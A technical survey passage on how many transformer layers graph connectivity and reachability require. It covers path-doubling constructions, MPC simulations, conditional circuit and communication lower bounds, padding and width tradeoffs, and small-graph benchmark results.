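The connectivity algorithm starts from path doubling. If every vertex adds an edge to each vertex two steps away, all distances shrink by half. After about log₂ D repetitions, every pair of vertices in a component is joined by an edge. But the graph can then have n² edges, far too many for machines that can store little more than the original graph.

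In an undirected graph, two vertices joined by an edge belong to the same component, so an algorithm can merge them to save memory. Suppose every vertex has at least d neighbours. The algorithm picks each vertex as a leader with probability about (log n)/d, then merges every other vertex into a neighbouring leader. This leaves about n/d vertices, up to logarithmic factors. Each now has more memory, so it can be given more neighbours before the next merge. Andoni and colleagues used this scheme in 2018. In their version, vertices that had reached the current target number of neighbours had to wait for the rest, so each of the O(log log n) phases could take O(log D) rounds.

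*Near-Optimal Massively Parallel Graph Connectivity* (Behnezhad, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2019) eliminated the waiting by giving each vertex its own budget for neighbours. A vertex whose budget is too small to connect to every vertex two steps away moves up a level, which raises its budget to the power 1.25. After O(log log n) levels, the budget is large enough for the whole graph.

To show that the log D and log log n terms add instead of multiplying, their proof places one coin on each of the at most D + 1 vertices of a shortest path. When a shortcut replaces part of the path, the coins on the removed vertices move to nearby vertices that remain. The proof shows that a vertex at level j that is still on the path after i steps holds at least 1.25^(i−j) coins. Since there are at most D + 1 coins and the highest level is O(log log n), the path must shrink to constant length within O(log D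 + log log n) steps.

Coy and Czumaj (2021), in *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity*, replaced the random choices with deterministic ones, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use this version. The log log term comes from the time the budgets take to grow. If the total memory is n^(1+γ) instead of just enough for the graph, budgets start at a fixed power of n, so a constant number of levels is enough and the algorithm takes O(log D) rounds. If δ is slightly below ε/4 and γ is below δ, the simulation theorem gives O(log D) layers and width O(N^(4δ) log N), which is at most of order N^ε. MPC machines can also simulate transformers, which gives a conditional lower bound of the same order on depth.

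The number of vertices affects memory but has little effect on the number of rounds, because each halving shortens all distances at once. A network of a million people who are all within 16 steps of each other needs four halvings, while a chain of a million vertices needs about 20. Behnezhad and colleagues point out that most real-world graphs have very small diameters. Merrill and Sabharwal's table of vertex pairs also stops changing after about log₂ D doublings, although their theorem uses log₂ n to cover the worst case.

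Such an argument can be less general than it seems. HashToMin, an earlier method, finishes in O(log k) rounds on every path of k edges but needs more than O(log D) rounds on some graphs of diameter D. Behnezhad and colleagues found that a preprint claiming a simpler O(log D) algorithm had inferred that bound from an O(log k) bound on paths.

### Networks that communicate only along edges

Graph neural networks based on message passing can move information only one edge per layer, no matter how wide their vectors are. Narrow vectors add a second limit, because many vertices may have to send information through the same few edges.

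Andreas Loukas derived bounds that combine the two by comparing these networks with computers that can send short messages only along the links of a fixed network. One task is to decide whether a marked subset of a graph's edges connects all its vertices. According to the version in Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, a network with L layers and width m that solves it on n vertices must satisfy

$$L\sqrt m=\tilde\Omega(\sqrt n),$$

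where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With a million vertices and width 100, that means on the order of 100 layers. If the width is n^ε, depth has to grow at least like n^((1−ε)/2), a power of n instead of its logarithm. A transformer of logarithmic depth and width N^ε can solve the same task by ignoring the unmarked edges.

Networks without vertex names are even weaker. They cannot distinguish one cycle of six vertices from two cycles of three, because every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so all vertices always have identical records. Giving vertices distinct names removes this obstacle, but the bound above still applies.

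### Doubling with distances

To find shortest paths, each pair of vertices needs a number instead of a yes/no value. Let d₀(i, j) be the weight of the edge from i to j, 0 if i = j, and infinity if there is no edge. Each doubling then computes

$$d_{\ell+1}(i,j)=\min_{k}\bigl(d_\ell(i,k)+d_\ell(k,j)\bigr).$$

Addition replaces AND, and the minimum replaces OR. If no weight is negative, d_ℓ(i, j) is the smallest total weight of any path from i to j with at most 2^ℓ edges. The proof is the same as for reachability.

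Take a directed graph with edges A→B (weight 2), B→C (weight 3), C→D (weight 1), A→C (weight 7) and A→D (weight 10).

| Pair | One edge | Up to two edges | Up to four edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A to C | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| A to D | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B to D | ∞ | 4 | 4 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For A to D, the first doubling finds the route through C, with weight 7 + 1 = 8. It also lowers the distance from A to C to 5. The second doubling uses this value and gets 5 + 1 = 6. D was known to be reachable from A from the start, but finding the shortest distance took two doublings. The number of doublings depends on how many edges the lightest path has, not on its weight.

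For unweighted graphs, yes/no tables are enough to compute distances. A network that keeps every table from the Boolean doublings, for 1, 2, 4 edges and so on, can find the largest radius at which the target is still out of reach by trying to add each power of two, starting with the largest. On the chain of eight vertices, vertex 8 is not within 4 edges of vertex 1, nor within 4 + 2 = 6, but it is within 6 + 1 = 7. The largest radius out of reach is therefore 6, and the distance is 7. The search adds one round for each table, and each matrix token needs to store only about log₂ n bits. Merrill and Sabharwal's token layout can therefore also compute distances in logarithmic depth, with n³ padding tokens as before.

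### Why distances cost more than connectivity

Merging vertices saves memory in the connectivity algorithm, but it fails for distances because the edge between two merged neighbours no longer adds to path length. Merging also fails for directed reachability. If A→B and C→B are the only edges, merging all three vertices would make C appear reachable from A.

The two difficulties are related because a question about distances in an undirected graph can encode directed reachability. Given a directed graph with n vertices, we can build an undirected graph from n + 1 copies of its vertices, in layers numbered 0 to n. For each directed edge u→v, the new graph has an edge between u in each layer and v in the next. It also has an edge between each vertex and its own copy in the next layer. A route from s in layer 0 to t in layer n needs at least n steps. It takes exactly n only if every step goes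 to the next layer, in which case each step either follows a directed edge of the original graph or stays at the same vertex. So the distance is n exactly when t is reachable from s.

This is why shortest path is NL-complete even on undirected graphs, whereas undirected connectivity is in L. L and NL may be equal, so the extra resources that known methods use for shortest path may not be necessary.

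### Retrieval, parallelizable and search tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues sort graph problems into three classes by the size of transformer known to solve them. They call padding tokens "pause tokens". In the table, N is on the order of the number of vertices plus edges, ε is a constant that can be arbitrarily small, and ε′ is a positive constant smaller than ε.

| Class | Examples | Layers | Width | Padding tokens |
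|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | number of vertices or edges, existence of an edge, number of edges at a vertex | 1 | O(log N) | none |
| Parallelizable, narrow | undirected connectivity, cycle check, planarity | O(log N) | O(N^ε) | O(N^(4−ε′)) |
| Parallelizable, wide | the same problems | O(log N) | O(N^(1/2+ε)) | none |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | O(log N) | O(N^(1/2+ε)) | none |

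Connectivity can be solved without the padding or the wide vectors, as the theorem on components shows. The table includes padding because it covers the whole class of parallelizable problems. MPC algorithms can translate any problem in this class into any other in a constant number of rounds, but these translations may need total memory of order N⁴.

The exponent 1/2 comes from a general MPC method for circuits of depth log² n, which takes O(log n) rounds but requires local memory above √n. The method covers all of NL. It became usable only with the improved simulation, because the older one would have needed vectors of length N² or more. In sparse graphs, where N is proportional to n, the width is slightly more than √n. In dense graphs, where N is close to n², the width is slightly more than n, so the vectors are no shorter than if each stored a whole row of the matrix.

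Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues left open whether narrow transformers with padding can solve search tasks in logarithmic depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, published a year later, shows that they can for directed reachability. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues' equivalence theorem then implies that the other search tasks need only a constant number of extra layers and O(N³) more padding tokens. Whether narrow transformers can solve these tasks in logarithmic depth without large amounts of padding is still open.

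One layer can solve retrieval tasks because a single average determines the answer. To count vertices, the last token attends equally to itself, with value 1, and to all vertex tokens, with value 0. The average is 1/(|V| + 1), where |V| is the number of vertices, and the feedforward part inverts this to recover |V|.

For connectivity, shortest path and cycle check, one layer is not enough unless the width times the number of heads is at least of order N/log N. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture. It considers two people who each hold a list of r bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same place. They build a graph with r parallel routes from s to t, where route i is complete only if both lists have a 1 in place i. A single attention layer reduces the first person's edges to one weighted average and one normalising number per head. If the layer could solve the task,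 sending these numbers to the second person would settle the question, and any method of settling it requires the two to exchange at least r bits.

Counting triangles is not in any of the three classes. It needs only O(log log N) layers at width N^ε, with padding if the graph is dense, so some problems that involve the whole graph do not need logarithmic depth.

### Trained models on small graphs

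Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues also trained models on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about random graphs with 5 to 20 vertices. Their small transformer had about 60 million parameters, 12 layers and width 768, and was trained on 1,000 or 100,000 examples of each task. They compared it with graph neural networks and with T5, a pretrained language model of 11 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. The graph network is MPNN, a message-passing network, and the last column gives the best result from prompting larger language models of the time without training them on the task.

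| Task | Graph network, 1,000 / 100,000 | Small transformer, 1,000 / 100,000 | T5, 1,000 | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 94.0 / 94.4 | 92.9 / 98.0 | 98.4 | 84.9 |
| Shortest path | 66.8 / 72.6 | 57.4 / 97.1 | 92.8 | 40.4 |
| Edges at a vertex | 99.4 / 99.8 | 31.6 / 91.7 | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| Cycle check | 99.0 / 100.0 | 97.1 / 98.0 | 98.0 | 76.0 |

The graph network learned local tasks from few examples, but the small transformer overtook it on connectivity and shortest path with more data. According to the paper's text, the graph network does better than the small transformer on shortest path even with larger training sets, but in the paper's reported results the transformer is ahead by 24.5 points with 100,000 examples. These results also weaken the paper's suggestion that shortest path needs a very large model, since 60 million parameters were enough.

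These results are weak evidence for the theory of depth. The average test graph had about 12 vertices and 40 edges, more than half of all possible edges, so most distances must have been very short. A 12-layer model could have followed such paths one edge at a time. In the cycle task, the shortest cycle was almost always a triangle, which a local check can find. Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) report in *Less is More* that 82 percent of the original cycle-check graphs contained a cycle, so always answering "yes" would score about 82 percent. One of the graph networks in the comparison scored 83.2 percent with either amount of data.

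Later work improved the scores mainly by letting models do more than one forward pass. Shirai and colleagues balanced the answers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its search step by step on directed graphs of 20 to 100 vertices. It reached 98.2 percent on reachability with depth-first search and 99.6 percent with breadth-first search. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a program for each GraphQA task. Its average rose from 61.3 to 99.9 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for the best earlier method without code.

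Newer benchmarks use larger graphs or longer inputs. *GTA* (2026) tests connectivity and other graph problems on graphs of 15 to 40 vertices, and reports scores across its tasks of 47.6 percent for GPT-4o and 82.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, each with its best graph format. *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports 84.6 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on counting reachable vertices in real-world graphs, both at low reasoning effort.

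## Why fewer than logarithmically many layers should fail

All the connectivity networks described so far need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the distances in the graph. Nobody has proved that this growth is necessary, but two arguments, each resting on a conjecture, suggest that it is. The circuit argument translates a transformer's layers into layers of logic gates and rules out any fixed depth. The communication argument translates them into rounds of messages between machines and, for narrow vectors, rules out every depth that grows more slowly than the logarithm.

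### The circuit argument

The argument uses AC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates but no majority gates. The argument has three premises.

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n) bits per coordinate computes only functions in TC0.
2. An AC0 circuit can translate every problem in NL into directed reachability, and every problem in L into undirected reachability.
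3. TC0 differs from NL (for directed graphs) or from L (for undirected graphs).

If a fixed-depth transformer could decide directed reachability, then by premises 1 and 2 all of NL would be in TC0, because an AC0 translation followed by a TC0 circuit is itself a TC0 circuit. This would contradict premise 3.

Researchers have proved premise 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual method, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Most operations combine a few numbers of O(log n) bits, but attention averages n of them. Constant-depth circuits can compute this average with threshold gates, but not with AND, OR and NOT gates alone. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and so does any fixed number of layers. The premise also holds when the vectors' length is a power of n. In that case the transformers can compute everything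 in TC0, so the premise would be false for any smaller class.

The translation in premise 2 must be simple. One that could use logarithmic memory might solve a problem in L by itself and output a trivial graph, so it wouldn't show that reachability is hard. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) cites Neil Immerman's 1983 proof that AC0 is enough for the directed case. For undirected graphs, we can start from a deterministic machine. Each of its states has at most one successor, so if we ignore the direction of the steps, the starting state is in the same component as the accepting state exactly when the machine's run ends in the accepting state.

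Premise 3 is the conjecture. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) relies on slightly stronger assumptions, L ≠ NL for directed graphs and NC1 ≠ L for undirected ones. According to *On the Reachability Problem on Monoid-Labelled Undirected Graphs* (2026), reachability is in L for directed graphs in which every vertex has as many incoming as outgoing edges, so for these graphs, as for undirected ones, the argument needs TC0 ≠ L.

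The conclusion covers only depths that stay constant as the graph grows. It leaves open whether log log n or √(log n) layers would be enough. For a million vertices, each of these is between four and five, compared with about 20 for log₂ n. A transformer with log log n layers corresponds to a threshold circuit with depth of order log log n, which might solve reachability even if TC0 ≠ NL. The argument also gives no limit for a particular model and graph size, such as 32 layers and 1,000 vertices.

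### A proof for coarser arithmetic

If every coordinate has only a constant number of bits, fixed-depth transformers stay within AC0, and we can prove that they fail at connectivity without relying on a conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is easy to write as a reachability problem. For a string of n bits, the graph has two rows of n + 1 vertices, one labelled "even" and the other "odd". If bit i is 0, two straight edges join column i − 1 to column i, one in each row. If bit i is 1, two crossing edges join the columns instead. The path that starts at the left end of the even row ends in the odd row exactly when the number of ones is odd.

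For the string 101, the path goes from the even row to the odd row, stays there, and returns to the even row. Each possible edge depends on a single bit, so a circuit for reachability could compute parity with almost no changes. The same graph works whether or not its edges are directed.

Johan Håstad later showed that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need depth of order log n / log log n to compute parity. So constant-precision transformers whose depth grows more slowly than this also fail to compute parity. With O(log n) bits of precision, a layer can count, which makes parity easy.

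### Running a transformer on many small machines

The communication argument reverses the simulation from the previous section. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that an MPC protocol can reproduce a transformer with a constant number of rounds per layer. Let m be the width, H the number of heads per layer, and N the number of tokens. If mH is of order N^δ and each machine has a memory of order N^δ′, with δ < δ′ < 1, then L layers take

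$$O\!\left(\frac{L}{\delta'-\delta}\right)$$

rounds on O(N²) machines. These machines have three roles:

- A token machine holds one token's vector, computes its queries, keys and values, and later applies the feedforward part.
- An inner-product machine handles one pair of tokens and computes the score between the query of one and the key of the other.
- Propagation machines form trees that carry data between the other two kinds.

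The trees are necessary because of the limit on messages. With a million tokens, mH = 100 and a memory of 40,000 words, a token machine would have to transmit 100 million words in one round to send its queries directly to a million inner-product machines. Instead it sends them to 100 propagation machines. Each of these forwards them to 100 more, and each of those forwards them to 100 inner-product machines, so the queries reach 100³ = 1,000,000 machines in three steps. Keys and values travel through separate trees.

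On the way back, each inner-product machine sends up its exponentiated score and the value vector. Each propagation machine combines what it receives from below into one weighted average and one total weight, which keeps messages short. The token machine ends up with the softmax average over all tokens. For hard attention, machines can instead pass up the highest score so far, the number of tokens with that score and the average of their values. With these figures, the protocol takes nine rounds per layer and uses about a trillion machines. The number of machines does not matter for the argument as long as it is at most polynomial in N.

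### One cycle or two

A transformer that decided connectivity in very few layers would therefore give a protocol that does so in very few rounds. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture excludes this even for a simple family of graphs. With eight vertices, the two cases look like this:

```
One cycle of eight          Two cycles of four

1 - 2 - 3 - 4               1 - 2      5 - 6
|           |               |   |      |   |
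8 - 7 - 6 - 5               4 - 3      8 - 7
```

Six of the eight edges are the same in both graphs. The left one also has 4–5 and 8–1, while the right one has 4–1 and 8–5. As with the six-vertex example in the previous section, counting the edges at each vertex does not distinguish the two graphs.

In larger cycles, the surroundings of a vertex look like a simple path until you look all the way around the cycle. To distinguish one cycle of a million vertices from two of half a million, you have to look about 250,000 edges in each direction from a vertex. Path doubling covers that distance in 18 steps. MPC machines can send messages to any other machine, so a faster method is conceivable. But the conjecture is that telling the two cases apart takes Ω(log n) rounds, meaning at least a constant times log n, for every memory bound n^δ with δ < 1 and any polynomial number of machines.

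From this, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky derive a bound on depth. Fix a constant ε between 0 and 1 and let D be at least N^ε. Suppose a transformer decides connectivity for every input graph whose components have diameter at most D. If the conjecture is true, then

$$mH=O(D^{1-\varepsilon})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L=\Omega(\log D).$$

The transformer may read many more edges than the cycles contain, so the protocol makes enough copies of the unknown graph to fill the input. It then chooses one vertex and joins its counterpart in every other copy to the one in the first copy. The result is connected if the unknown graph is one cycle, but if it is two, the cycles without the chosen vertex remain separate. With n vertices per copy, the longest distance is at most n + 2, because a path needs up to n/2 edges to reach the chosen vertex, two linking edges, and up to n/2 edges in the other copy. Choosing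 n at about D/2 keeps this below D.

This lower bound matches the O(log D) layers of the connectivity transformer in the previous section, up to a constant factor. The bound requires D to be at least a power of N, so it does not cover graph families whose diameter grows only like log N, as in many social networks.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extended the bound to all problems they call parallelizable and to inputs with polynomially many padding tokens. Padding an input to N^(1+α) tokens deepens the propagation trees, which multiplies the number of rounds by at most a constant times 1 + α. So if the conjecture holds, a narrow network still needs at least logarithmic depth even with Merrill and Sabharwal's n³ padding tokens. The bound also covers directed reachability, since listing every edge in both directions turns an undirected graph into a directed one with the same answers.

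| | Circuit argument | Communication argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | TC0 ≠ NL or TC0 ≠ L | One versus two cycles |
| Depths excluded | Constant | Anything that grows more slowly than log D |
| Width covered | Any power of n | Width times heads at most of order D^(1−ε) |
| Feedforward part | A small network of fixed depth | Any function |
| Padding covered | Any power of n | Any power of n |

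The width condition is essential. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with two layers and width O(n) can distinguish one cycle from two. It collects all n edges in one token, and the feedforward part then computes the answer from them. This does not contradict the circuit argument, which applies only when the feedforward part has fixed depth.

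The lower bound is weak for practical sizes. A million tokens can list 500,000 edges. If telling cycles of that size apart took exactly log₂ n rounds, or about 19, then at nine rounds per layer a transformer would need at least three layers. Each doubling of the graph would raise the bound by a ninth of a layer, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's network adds two layers. If the conjecture is true, the argument establishes that depth has to keep growing with the logarithm of the graph's size.

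### Reasons to believe the cycle conjecture

One reason to believe the conjecture is that nobody has found a faster protocol, although connectivity is among the most studied problems in this model. Another is that a fast protocol for the cycles would speed up every problem in L. This follows from a result by Nanongkai and Scquizzato, summarised in *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing* (Schneider and Werthmann, 2025), that the conjecture is equivalent to some problem in L needing at least logarithmically many rounds. Schneider and Werthmann compare the consequences to those of refuting P ≠ NP, because many seemingly intractable problems would become solvable within the bounds at once.

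As in the circuit argument, a weaker conjecture is enough for directed reachability, namely that some problem in NL needs that many rounds.

The cycle conjecture also implies that NC1 ≠ L, because MPC protocols can evaluate shallow circuits very quickly. It follows that TC0 ≠ L, which is the circuit argument's assumption. These implications also make the conjecture very difficult to prove.

### Why a proof would separate P from NC1

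In a circuit whose gates have at most two inputs, a gate's output depends on at most 2^k values from k levels below. A machine with room for 1,024 bits can therefore collect the values a gate depends on from ten levels below and compute the gate's output locally. With one machine per gate, the machines can evaluate ten levels of the circuit per round.

An NC1 circuit with 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, might have depth 5 · 20 = 100. If each machine can hold the square root of the input size, or 2¹⁰ bits, the protocol computes 10 levels per round and finishes in ten rounds. With 2⁴⁰ inputs, the depth doubles to 200, but each machine holds 2²⁰ bits, so the protocol computes 20 levels per round and still finishes in ten. Given polynomially many machines, every problem in NC1 takes only a constant number of rounds.

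Proving that a problem in P needs a number of rounds that grows without limit would show that the problem is not in NC1. It would therefore prove P ≠ NC1, which researchers have been trying to do for decades. The cycle problem is in L, so such a proof for it would also show that L ≠ NC1. If L = NC1, then, the conjecture is false.

The best-known general method for lower bounds in this model cannot prove that a problem needs more than a constant number of rounds. If each machine receives at most s bits per round, then after r rounds every output bit is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most s^r. A function whose polynomial has degree d therefore needs at least log d / log s rounds. But a function of n bits has degree at most n, so with s = n^δ the method can prove a lower bound of at most 1/δ rounds, or two rounds for a million input bits and s = 1,000.

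The obstacle applies to transformers too. Padded transformers can run MPC protocols with about one layer per round, so they can solve every problem in NC1 with a constant number of layers if their feedforward parts can compute any function. An unconditional proof that connectivity requires growing depth in this model would again separate L from NC1.

The circuit argument's assumption is no easier to prove. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that nobody has an explicit lower bound against threshold circuits beyond a small constant depth, and that strong bounds are missing even for depth three.

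### Depth bounds that need no conjecture

A few lower bounds avoid these obstacles by covering less. The single-layer bound in the previous section is one example. Yehudai and colleagues prove another for any number of layers. Their task is to find two vertices u and v with edges in both directions, u→v and v→u, when each token starts with one full row of the adjacency matrix. With p bits of precision and residual connections, a transformer must satisfy

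$$m\,p\,H\,L=\Omega(n).$$

If the width is n^(1−ε) and p and H are at most logarithmic, depth has to grow like n^ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is far more than log n. But we learn little about joining paths from this bound. The difficulty comes from the input format, because a narrow vector cannot hold a row of n bits. If each token held one edge instead, the token for u→v could look up v→u in a single attention step. For graphs with at most d edges per vertex, Yehudai and colleagues themselves give a one-layer solution of width O(d log n).

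*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) proves that for every fixed L, a causal transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n to compose L functions given in an input of n tokens. Composing functions is like following a path through a graph in which every vertex has one outgoing edge, so this is a proven lower bound for a task close to reachability.

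The theorem does not show that general transformers need logarithmic depth. L stays fixed while the input grows, so the theorem does not cover paths whose length grows with the graph. It also depends on causal attention, and an unmasked transformer can solve the same task with exponentially fewer layers. The doubling networks of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Ma and Sojoudi both use unmasked heads, so the theorem does not apply to them.

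Extending the theorem to unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Chen, Peng and Wu showed that such an extension would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. A standard technique for proving circuit lower bounds, fixing most of the inputs at random to simplify the circuit, does not work on these gates.

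### The conjectures after autumn 2026

AI systems settled several well-known questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but the results announced by early December did not include TC0 versus NC1, L versus NL or the cycle conjecture. In October, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* still listed L ≠ NL, NC1 ≠ L and the cycle conjecture as assumptions. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts on the same blog that OpenAI's October collection contained no proof of P ≠ NP, or even of some much weaker statements about circuits. On 3 December, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP.

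The result closest to reachability is William Hoza's proof in November that NL = UL, as Fortnow's blog reported. UL contains the problems that a guessing machine with logarithmic memory can solve with at most one successful run of guesses on each input. Klaus Reinhardt and Eric Allender had shown that such a machine can single out one path in a directed graph if it receives some extra information in advance. Hoza found a way to compute that information in logarithmic memory. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) had called the question of whether NL = UL a big intermediate step towards NL versus L. Hoza's result means that L equals NL exactly if L equals UL, which remains open.

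Neither argument relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October. That hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Reachability is already fast on an ordinary computer, where a textbook search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The open question is how much of that search can run in parallel.

The refutation is still a reason for some caution about the cycle conjecture, because the evidence for both conjectures included a long failure to find a better algorithm. The new 3-SAT algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√(log n)) time, which reduces the exponent by a factor of only √(log n). Reducing the number of MPC rounds by the same factor would refute the cycle conjecture, although the number would still grow with the size of the graph.

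## What width, padding tokens and chain of thought can replace

Both lower bounds on depth assume a single forward pass. The communication argument also assumes narrow vectors, and the circuit argument assumes a feedforward part of fixed depth. Wider vectors or a chain of thought might therefore make up for missing layers. Both arguments still apply when padding tokens are added, but these tokens determine how much a network can compute in parallel.

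### A whole graph in one token

Yehudai and colleagues give each vertex one token, which starts with the vertex's row of the adjacency matrix. To tell one cycle from two, the first feedforward part has to identify the vertex's two neighbours. It computes the sum of their numbers and the sum of the squares of those numbers, which together determine the pair. In the cycle of eight from the previous section, vertex 1 has neighbours 2 and 8, so its token gets 10 and 68. The token then stores the numbers of the vertex and its neighbours in three coordinates reserved for that vertex in a vector of length 3n, and leaves the rest at zero. In the second layer, a head attends equally to all n tokens and multiplies the average by n. This adds up the vectors, so every token receives the complete list of edges, and the second feedforward part determines whether they form one cycle or two.

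A dense graph can have almost n²/2 edges, too many for 3n coordinates. For general connectivity, Yehudai and colleagues sketch a solution based on Ahn, Guha and McGregor's 2012 algorithm. Every vertex has a list with one slot for each pair of vertices. If an edge joins u and v, the slot for that pair holds +1 in one endpoint's list and −1 in the other's. Adding up the lists of a group of vertices cancels every edge inside the group and leaves only the edges that lead out of it. A random projection compresses each list to a length polynomial in log n. The projection preserves sums, and with high probability the algorithm can recover an outgoing edge from a group's compressed sum. The algorithm finds an edge out of every group, merges the groups these edges connect, adds their compressed lists and repeats. Each round at least halves the number of unfinished groups, so log₂ n rounds are enough.

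The compressed lists take O(n log³ n) memory in total. Ignoring constants, that is about a million numbers for a thousand vertices, the same as the adjacency matrix. For a million vertices, the lists take about 8 billion numbers, while the adjacency matrix takes a trillion.

The table lists the widths that are enough at fixed depth when each token starts with one row of the matrix.

| Task | Width |
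|---|---|
| Number of edges at a vertex | O(log n) |
| One cycle or two | O(n) |
| Connectivity, with high probability | O(n) times a power of log n |
| Counting copies of a fixed k-vertex graph | O(n^(2−1/k)) |
| Any graph problem | O(n²) |

The last row is nearly optimal for some problems, such as deciding whether a list of edge pairs, each giving two consecutive steps, forms a single round trip through every edge. Yehudai and colleagues fold a cycle of about n²/2 vertices onto n vertices and keep all its edges. If the cycle conjecture holds, a transformer of width O(n^(2−ε)) therefore needs at least logarithmic depth for this task.

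They also trained models with about 100,000 parameters on graphs of 50 or 100 vertices, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. All shapes were about equally accurate on connectivity, and the shallow models trained and ran much faster, probably because a GPU computes the coordinates of one layer in parallel but must compute layers in sequence. These results are weak evidence about long paths. In two of the four families of random graphs, the connected examples came from settings that produce more edges, so a model can often get the answer by counting edges. Sparse random graphs also often contain isolated vertices, which show up as rows of zeros, and random graphs dense enough to be connected tend to have short distances between vertices.

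### Depth inside the feedforward part

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any power of n, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can compute its weights. Under the usual conjectures, such a transformer cannot solve connectivity. Yehudai and colleagues solve it with two layers and a width only slightly above n.

The two results are compatible because they allow different computations within a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's feedforward part has one hidden layer. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do this, so a fixed number of such layers stays in TC0. Yehudai and colleagues let the feedforward part compute any function of the token's vector, so once attention has gathered the whole graph into one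 token, the feedforward part can solve connectivity by itself.

Yehudai and colleagues point out that this feedforward part needs only polynomially many units, because a network of such units can imitate an efficient algorithm. But the imitation needs depth, since all log₂ n rounds of the merging algorithm above take place between the second attention step and the output. A feedforward part with one hidden layer of polynomial size would be in TC0 and would fail if TC0 ≠ L. A single hidden layer could store an answer for every possible graph, but only with exponentially many units. The figure of two layers therefore counts only rounds of attention. Feedforward parts in common language models have a single hidden layer, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's model.

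Width is still useful under that restriction. Yehudai and colleagues give another construction, of width O(n), in which O(L) layers compute the L-th power of the adjacency matrix A. Each token attends to its neighbours and averages their rows of the previous power. They suggest testing connectivity by checking that Aⁿ has no zeros, but this fails for a graph of just two vertices joined by an edge, because A² is then the identity matrix. Putting ones on the diagonal of A fixes this. The network would also be much shallower if each token attended not only to its neighbours but to all vertices already marked in its current row, as in Ma and Sojoudi's network. One hidden layer can turn the positive entries of the average back into ones. So n tokens of width O(n) can double the path length they cover in each layer without padding, but they still need about log₂ n layers.

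### Why padding cannot stand in for layers

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. It was already known that these transformers can solve only problems in TC0, and the paper shows that they can solve all of them.

Every problem in TC0 can be written as a logical formula with a fixed number of variables and the quantifiers "for some", "for all" and "for most pairs". If the formula has k variables, the network uses n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning values to the variables. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at all these tokens at once. To evaluate "for some" over one variable, a token averages the truth values at the tokens that agree with it on every other variable and checks whether the result is above 1/(2n),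 as in the connectivity network.

Padding therefore has to grow with the number of variables, and depth with the number of nested levels. The connectivity network's statement B_ℓ(i, j), that a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j, is a formula of this kind. The inner formulas can reuse the names i, j and k, so n³ padding tokens are enough for every ℓ. But each doubling adds an AND and a "for some", so the network uses two layers for each doubling.

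More padding can reduce the number of rounds, but only by a constant factor. Suppose each padding token stands for a route with b − 1 intermediate vertices instead of one. It can then join b known paths at once, so each round multiplies the covered length by b, and log_b n rounds are enough. This takes n^(b+1) padding tokens. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the cost rises quickly:

| Paths joined per round | Rounds | Padding tokens |
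|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10⁹ |
| 4 | 5 | 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 2 | 10⁹⁹ |

The number of rounds can stay constant as the graph grows only if b grows as a power of n, and n^(b+1) would then no longer be polynomial.

For every d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomial padding that loop a block on the order of log^d n times solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class for threshold circuits of depth O(log^d n). In the proof, the transformer first writes out the circuit for the given input length. This takes only logarithmic memory, so by the extension of the connectivity theorem to all of NL, the transformer can do it in logarithmically many loops. It then uses further loops to evaluate the circuit level by level.

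Depth cannot fully replace workspace either. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so one layer on N tokens does about N² comparisons, while a TC0 circuit may have N³ gates or more. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, fixed-depth transformers with on the order of log N bits per token cannot solve some problems in TC0, unless all TC0 circuits can be shrunk to a size below some fixed power of N.

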